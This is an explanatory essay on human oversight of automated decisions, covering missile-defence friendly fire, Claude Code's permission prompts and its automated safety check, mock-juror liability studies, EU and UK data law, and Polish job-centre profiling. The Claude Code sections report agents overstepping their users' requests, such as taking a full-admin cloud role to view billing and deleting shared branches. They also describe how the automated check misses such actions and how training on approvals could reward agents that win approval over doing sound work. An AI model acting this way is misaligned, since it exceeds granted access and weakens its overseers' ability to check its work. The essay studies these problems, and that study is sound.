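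According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley later led the Army's work on operator vigilance and knew the investigators, but he wrote the paper 13 years afterwards and calls it a mostly personal story. If Hawley is right, the commanders had improvised an approval step in which the order to prepare was also the order to fire. Either way, the agreement between the two batteries was weak confirmation, because both used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake. An Army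 board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the classification was so often wrong when it mattered

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several failings behind the accidents, including unreliable IFF and poor links between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which the batteries did not face. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

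Patriot's two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties were about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of its 11 engagements. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, a system that misclassifies very few aircraft can still be wrong about a large share of the threats it reports. A crew who had learned that Patriot was highly reliable would not expect its threat reports to be wrong so often.

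The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful that people can use it well, because it is hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. An Army general who asked for help after the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests, particularly when events do not follow the script.

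Requiring approval can also make a defence too slow. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. Hawley still favours a highly automated mode for an attack by many missiles at once, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve each launch.

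### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, a shipboard air defence system, has much the same choice of modes as Patriot. CSET compares how the Army and Navy used them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred people to decide, and several qualified sailors would work on identifying a radar track even when the system could do it automatically. The Navy also warned them in a 1991 training manual that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might not be working properly.

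The comparison is useful because the technology is so similar, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported that it was a military aircraft and descending.

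A more recent case resembles the Tornado accident. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how an Aegis cruiser fired at two American jets in December 2024, during an attack by Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected before the cruiser's missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

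The Navy's investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. They also found that the ship's IFF and its data link to other forces had been failing, and that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Calls to cease fire, they found, went unheeded or unheard. The captain had the authority to refuse, but the crew could not give him an accurate picture of the situation.

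In both the Tornado and the Gettysburg cases, a broken identification system looked the same as an aircraft that had failed to identify itself. With a display that distinguished "no reply" from "our equipment is faulty", the Gettysburg's crew would have known to look for other evidence. Such a display would not have helped the Patriot crew, because the fault was in the Tornado. They needed another source, such as a list of the aircraft due to pass overhead.

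These accidents show that a person can wrongly consent to a launch because they misread good information, as on the Vincennes, or because the information is bad. Requiring a more deliberate approval might help with misreading but does nothing about bad information. The accidents don't show which service had the better policy, because nobody has counted how many wrong launches people prevented under each policy, and the ships and batteries faced different threats.

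### Approving an AI agent's commands

Missile crews rarely make firing decisions, but a programmer working with an AI agent may approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, the Anthropic agent used in the farming study, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

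A high approval rate isn't a problem in itself. If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who checks each one carefully will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably routine. It also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

They may well do so, but the two figures don't prove it. A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough for someone to reject it. If people objected to 3% of steps and judged each step separately, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without looking at any step more closely. People can also send back a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

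Users' settings are stronger evidence that the prompts were failing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed, so many users would have had no check on the agent's actions without an automated one.

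To measure how well people review these prompts, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

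Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a refusal was most needed. The 5% figure rests on just six refusals.

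The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

### From manual approval to automated review

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default too. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and said that its published data came only from Claude Code.

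In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without any check. A separate AI model reviews most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user to ask, it stops.

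A tired reviewer might have approved one action that the check blocked inside Anthropic. Someone had asked for permission to view billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The role would have let the person view the billing information, so a reviewer who checked only whether the request had worked would have seen nothing wrong.

### How far the evidence goes

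The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read a command, and also knows which files matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. People with something at stake would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the automated check. That seems unlikely for routine prompts, though the gap could well be smaller than it was for the testers.

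Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers and doesn't show how any one person's attention changed over time. If people who approve quickly get through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of the group that saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, which would explain some of the fall. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and so is learning, since people who have seen 50 harmless prompts may expect that the next one is probably harmless too.

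The 89% may also overstate how well the check works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) may not be authorising the agent to overwrite the project's history.

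A catch rate also means little without the false override rate. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic does not report this rate for the testers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one for the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been more experienced or done less risky work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged. If auto-mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, for instance because they ran longer, such harm would be equally common among all sessions in both modes.

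The testers' results are therefore the best evidence for the new default, but they support it only as a replacement for the earlier kind of prompt. They don't show how well people would review actions if the software asked them less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see about eight prompts instead of 1,000, and would have good reason to read each one because about half the actions would be dangerous. Anthropic's system sometimes works this way, with the agent asking the user about a blocked action, but the experiment did not test it.

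Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement on switching approval prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on).

### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people approve requests without examining them, but they blame how companies design and deploy agents. The user wants the task finished but is also supposed to stop it if necessary. To judge a request, the user has to keep track of the agent's plan, what it has done and what each tool does, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces give users little help with this.

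Their larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice in finding evidence and questioning conclusions, the skills they need when the agent goes wrong, and beginners may never learn those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on those approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans, so training favours agents that produce them. Users then find even less to question, and approve faster. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is easier to measure than whether anyone checked the work.

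The paper reviews other research without adding a new experiment, and it presents the loop as a possibility. The evidence that reviewers become less careful is stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers, for example, happened within single sessions. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Anthropic's figures suggest, however, that one common way of adapting has been to turn the prompts off.

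Proposed remedies for reviewers who stop checking prompts include breaks, rotating people between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several reviewers. A break should restore some attention if reviewers are tired. But if they have learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless, a break won't change that, and only changing which actions trigger a prompt will help.

Mitchell and colleagues also want machine checks, but as a supplement to human review and for properties that need no judgment. Anthropic's check depends on a judgment about what the user authorised, which is its most common point of failure. The main disagreement is whether better design could raise people's catch rate far above 13.6%, which neither side has tested. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the machine, so even if a design works in an experiment, users might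 still choose "don't ask again".

If users lose practice at reviewing commands when an automated check does it for them, auto mode's fallback has a weakness. The user takes over approvals after the check has blocked the agent 20 times, when something is most likely to be wrong. By then the user may not have reviewed a command for hours and has to work out what the agent has been doing, much as the Patriot crews had to in their minute of panic.

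### What to ask, and what silence should mean

Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions gives them more time for each one. Someone who receives five plans an hour has time to read each of them, and can judge related actions better together than one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. This suits work that is easy to undo, but for anything else the person has to see the plan before the agent acts.

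With a large decision, such as the whole treatment plan, one click can still accept choices nobody looked at. The software can reduce this risk by showing what differs from the usual plan and what the person did not ask for. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent that departs from an approved plan should therefore ask for approval again.

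Prompts for single actions are best kept for those that nobody can undo. Making a payment, deleting the only copy of a file, and sending confidential data outside the company all need a prompt. An edit to a project file does not if the user can restore the previous version with one click. The need for a prompt depends on whether someone is likely to notice the mistake while it is still reversible. For example, a pharmacist can cancel a wrong antibiotic order before the nurse gives the drug, but only if the pharmacist has a reason to look at the order.

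The prompt should state what the action will do, especially where a familiar word could mean two things. One of Anthropic's agents, asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. "Delete 14 branches from the shared server?" is a better prompt than "Continue with cleanup?" Similarly, if Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, "fire" would have been a clearer order than "ready". The prompt should also show evidence that the machine did not use to reach its answer. For example, if the machine based a dose on last week's kidney result, the prompt should show today's.

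The designer must also decide what happens if nobody answers, and the screen should state it. This is a choice of default, so the comparison used earlier for fixed defaults applies. If *q* is the chance that the proposed action is right, going ahead is better than waiting if

q × harm of waiting > (1 − q) × harm of a wrong action

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old test data, and the deletion is 99% likely to be right. Waiting for an answer would waste an hour of work. If restoring wrongly deleted data would take 20 hours, the agent should go ahead after allowing a reasonable time for a veto, because the expected loss is 0.2 hours from deleting and 0.99 hours from waiting. If recreating the data would take more than 99 hours, the agent should wait. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *q*, the probability that the action is right. The Patriot crew would have greatly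 overestimated the chance that they were facing a real missile, because their training had focused on recognising threats and not on identifying false alarms.

A veto window also has to be long enough for someone to notice the message, check the action and respond, and someone has to be available to do this. If these conditions don't hold, the aid is acting automatically, and the designer should justify it as an automatic system.

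Sometimes neither waiting for approval nor going ahead without it is acceptable. If the clinician who ordered an antibiotic has gone home, a patient with a spreading infection can't wait all night for the drug, but an unchecked dose may also be dangerous. The software could hold the order, show that the drug has not been sent, and after ten minutes pass the request to a named colleague on duty.

Stopping can also do harm if the agent is halfway through a job. If an agent takes a website offline to update it and then needs approval for the next step, the site stays down until somebody answers. The agent should ask for that approval before taking the site offline.

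## Who is responsible when the system selects first

Suppose a clinician signs an order for a preselected dose of 500 mg, which is too high and harms the patient. A software company wrote the formula, and the hospital chose to preselect its result and decided how many patients the clinician would see that day. Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and were in a position to understand what they were doing. Preselecting the dose can reduce both the clinician's part in causing the harm and their ability to understand the decision, even though they still sign the order.

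### Six actions or one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a decision aid that narrows people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On every flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

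In the first nine flights, the remaining actions always included the right one. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's.

Participants with only one action made better and faster flight decisions than the others, but they felt less responsible. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. The AI removed the worst actions first, and participants probably wouldn't have chosen most of those anyway.

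Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But on the tenth flight, when no action could have saved the drone, participants who had several useless actions felt more responsible than those who had one. Felt responsibility may therefore depend on how much choice people appear to have, and a designer could produce it with options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

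The responsibility that participants gave up did not clearly pass to the developer or the AI. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. For the AI, Faas and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, but conclude that its ratings did not change either. The participants were novices, and nobody was hurt when a drone crashed, so professionals handling real cases might feel differently.

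### The moral buffer

In a 2006 paper on accountability and interface design, Cummings calls an interface a moral buffer if it puts psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. Cummings compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks more readily when they could not see the victim. One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts how likely seriously ill patients are to die. If its forecast determined when to withdraw life support, the staff could tell themselves that the computer had made the decision.

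The drone experiment supports a narrow version of this argument, since the AI's help made participants feel less responsible only when it left them no alternative. A preselected dose leaves every other dose available, and the experiment did not test defaults. Clinicians might feel just as responsible for a dose they left unchanged as for one they typed.

One reply to Cummings is that the outcome matters more than how responsible anyone feels for it. A patient who gets the right dose has little reason to care whether the clinician felt responsible, and the F-16 pilots whose aircraft pulled up automatically are alive although nobody chose the manoeuvre. Faas and colleagues partly accept this, and question whether the law should require human oversight where the safest design gives the overseer no meaningful choice.

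However, feeling responsible can improve the outcome. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A clinician who expects to answer for the dose has more reason to open the tab with this morning's kidney result. The drone AI also never greyed out the only right action, which a real aid sometimes would. The reply is therefore strongest for aids that outperform their overseers even in unusual cases. It is weak where the overseer is supposed to catch the aid's serious mistakes, because the overseer needs a reason to look for them.

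Even if a better outcome justifies taking away someone's choice, it doesn't justify blaming that person when the aid fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral buffer and a crumple zone can exist in the same job, since a clinician may feel that the software made the decision and still be the one the patient sues.

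### What it costs to disagree

People who accept a wrong default can point out that the system chose it, an excuse they lose if they override a default and turn out to be wrong. Albright suggested that Kentucky's judges followed the bail recommendation partly for this reason. Bettelheim (2026) reports in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on experiments with mock jurors that quantified the risk for doctors.

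The main experiment, led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

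Some participants heard nothing about AI. The rest learned that an AI had also examined the scan and had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too. Some of this second group also learned the AI's error rates. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

| What the jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
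| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the chance of losing was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI, and 23 points higher than with an AI that had made the same mistake. In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Bettelheim adds that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's errors.

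Some of this penalty is reasonable, because a flag gives a radiologist more reason to look again. How much more depends on how often flags are false. If nine in ten are false, a radiologist who dismisses one after a careful look will usually be right. But juries see only the cases in which the radiologist missed a bleed, which is probably why the error rates made such a difference.

The penalty can lead a clinician away from the choice that is best for the patient. Suppose the form preselects 500 mg, the clinician thinks that 250 mg may be the right dose, and an overdose does ten times as much harm as an underdose. Let *p* be the chance that 500 mg is too high, and let *k* be how many times likelier a clinician is to be held liable for a wrong override than for wrongly accepting the default. If the damages are in proportion to the harm, a clinician who wants to minimise the legal risk will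 override only if

p × harm of an overdose > k × (1 − p) × harm of an underdose

If disagreeing carries no penalty, *k* is 1 and the clinician should lower the dose once *p* exceeds 9%, which is also the best threshold for the patient. The brain-bleed verdicts of 73% and 50% suggest a *k* of about 1.5, which raises the threshold to 13%. If the two errors did equal harm, the threshold would rise from 50% to 60%. Both shifts are modest, but they favour the default regardless of who set it or why.

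The same team later tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors. As before, the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already there, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the flag.

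A hospital could therefore have a legal reason to use person-first order, even though the medical trials found that it did not improve accuracy. Jurors may have been rewarding the second look rather than the order. A second look takes time on every scan but helps legally only in the few cases that lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the study, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

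### Following advice that departs from usual care

In both radiology experiments, the AI was right whenever the doctor disagreed with it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used a case in which following the AI could also end badly. Legal scholars had worried that doctors who took an AI's unusual advice would be easier to sue, because courts tend to favour standard care.

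In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults. They added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her physician had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

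All three groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, and rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about the same. But a physician who rejects standard advice gives an unusual dose, and one who rejects unusual advice gives the standard dose, so these comparisons vary the dose as well as whether the physician followed the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues report averages that make it possible to hold the dose constant. The next table shows how many points higher the rating was when the AI had recommended the dose the physician gave.

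| Who rated the decision | Physician gave the standard dose | Physician gave the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German physicians | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The 0.07 and the 0.24 could easily be due to chance. Among American adults, the AI's support added the same number of points whichever dose the physician gave, slightly more than the 0.29 points added by giving the standard dose. These two effects nearly cancel when a physician has to choose between unusual advice and standard care, so accepting and rejecting such advice looked equally reasonable. The German physicians, who stood in for court experts, gave the AI's support the most weight when the treatment was unusual. An AI's recommendation may therefore offer some protection to a doctor who departs from usual practice.

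These ratings were of one invented case, collected in 2023 and 2024, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. Real lawsuits involve lawyers, opposing experts and usually a settlement. Still, the radiology and cancer experiments both suggest that doctors who turn out to be wrong generally look worse if they disagreed with an AI.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield physicians when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. It also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors if they required a particular product. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

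The Alabama result gives vendors a reason to leave formal authority with the clinician, however much their default influences the decision. The association's proposal, by contrast, would shield doctors completely, which would give them less reason to check. A narrower rule could hold clinicians responsible for errors that a reasonable check would have revealed, and hold whoever chose the default or the workload responsible for the rest.

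### When a signature makes a decision human

A similar question in European data protection law is whether a decision that a person signed still counts as automated. For example, a bank might buy credit scores from an agency. If an applicant's score is low, the bank's software preselects "refuse", and the refusal takes effect when a loan officer signs the form. The officer can approve the loan instead, but has to write a reason.

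Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

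Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by adding a token signature. The person who signs must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If an officer signs every refusal unread, as reviewers often do, the decisions are still solely automated.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused an applicant after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

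The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was concerned that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't.

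Under the ruling, influence counts as well as formal authority, but the Court did not define how much influence "strongly" requires. A high rate of agreement between score and outcome doesn't prove that the score strongly influenced the decisions, since a careful officer might have refused most of the same people without it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR so that a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This rule took effect in February 2026. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it.

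Parliament also relaxed the rules that follow from the test. British organisations can now take significant decisions by machine on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

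The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively throughout the period of use. It does not cover individual decisions. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names.

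Making people aware of automation bias is a modest aim, since flawed recommendations in the ChatGPT trial misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the awareness duty would be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The bank's software company can warn loan officers about over-reliance, but the bank decides whether they have two minutes or twenty for each application. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither that article nor the awareness duty forbids a preselected refusal.

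Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

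The article-by-article text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Article 14 did not change. But the European Commission can now limit how the article applies to Annex I products if the safety laws for those products give equivalent protection.

If a system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that installs its loan software in November 2027 could therefore keep a poor default indefinitely without coming under Article 14, unless it significantly changes the software's design.

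### One refusal under four rules

The table applies the rules to two loan officers who sign the same preselected refusal. One signs without reading the applicant's file, while the other reads it, has the authority to approve the loan, and sometimes overrides such refusals.

| Rule | Officer signs unread | Officer weighs the case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the bank needs an exception and must provide safeguards | The bank's decision is not solely automated |
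| SCHUFA ruling | The agency's score is very probably an automated decision | The score may still be one, if the officer draws strongly on it |
| UK test | No meaningful human involvement, so the bank must provide safeguards | The safeguards don't apply if the involvement is meaningful |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Covers the software's design from 2 December 2027, if the software is new or significantly redesigned | The same |

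Under three of the four rules, the bank's or the agency's duties depend on something the signed form doesn't show, so the bank needs a way to prove that its officers are really involved. The SCHUFA ruling is the hardest to satisfy through better review, because an officer can think carefully about a case and still rely mostly on the score. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning could extend to a bank that calculates the score itself, but the Court did not have to decide that.

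Article 22 gives applicants the right to contest a refusal only if the decision was solely automated, so, oddly, a more conscientious officer can leave the applicant with fewer rights. For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely closes this gap. Its rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, let consumers ask for an explanation, express their view and request a review whenever automated processing is used to assess their creditworthiness, even if an officer took part.

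### The person on the other side of the form

Ji (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Work on human oversight usually asks whether the professional using the system exercises sound judgment. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it.

Suppose the applicant wants €20,000 to buy a van and start a delivery business. The form has two options, "refuse" and "approve". An excellent officer who understands automation bias might study the file and rightly refuse. But the applicant might have managed with €12,000 and a used van, or found a guarantor, or shown that a debt on the record was paid years ago. The form has no option for a smaller loan or a guarantor, and the file may not show that the debt was paid, so the officer could pass every test of meaningful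 involvement without considering any of these possibilities.

The law gives the rights to an explanation and a review to the applicant, not the officer, so the objection is too strong if it means that the law ignores the applicant. But these rights usually apply after the refusal. The refusal is then a default for the applicant too, because it stands unless they contest it, and people with little time or money may be the least likely to do so.

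Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns larger choices, such as a career, in which people are still working out what they want. Ji offers no evidence about which designs would help, but some changes are fairly obvious in the loan case. The form could include a field for the officer to enter the largest sum the bank would lend. The bank could also show applicants the data and the proposed refusal before the officer signs, while a correction can still change the outcome.

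## Testing whether the person still decides

A bank that must show its loan officers are really involved will probably start by counting how often they override the software. The count is easy to collect, but very different reviewers can have the same count. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 selections and 97% are right, leaving 30 wrong. Each reviewer in the table overrides 30 of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct selections wrongly changed |
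|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 |
| Catches half of the errors | 15 | 15 |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 |

The override rate mixes the catch rate, *c*, with the false override rate, *f*:

override rate = (1 − a)c + af

The total override rate alone isn't enough to work out *c* and *f*. But if the bank knows how often the aid is wrong, it can put an upper limit on the catch rate, which can't exceed the override rate divided by the aid's error rate. Officers who override 1% of this aid's selections catch at most a third of its errors, even if every override is right.

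An operator who never overrides the aid may still be reviewing its selections, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, takes the stricter view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". After 50 selections from this aid, there is a 22% chance that the operator hasn't met an error yet. After 200, the chance is about 0.2%, so an operator with no overrides has almost certainly missed an error, though perhaps after looking carefully. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. It recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

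### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software took eight answers from existing records and a clerk entered 16 more during an interview. The algorithm put about a third of people in the third profile, which gave them access to almost no help.

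Clerks could change the profile, but they had to type a reason, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. They changed 0.58% of profiles, and 49.3% of clerks made at least one change. The two figures are compatible, because a clerk who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, and changed 0.58% of the results would have made one or two changes.

Clerks rarely changed the profiling result, mostly because they lacked the time to consider it in detail. They also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The low rate didn't mean that they trusted profiling, since AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called it useless in their daily work.

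The rate also does not show how many wrong profiles went uncorrected. If independent experts had judged 10% of the profiles wrong, clerks could have openly corrected at most 5.8% of those. But a wrong profile is hard to define, because the algorithm itself defined the "employment potential" it measured.

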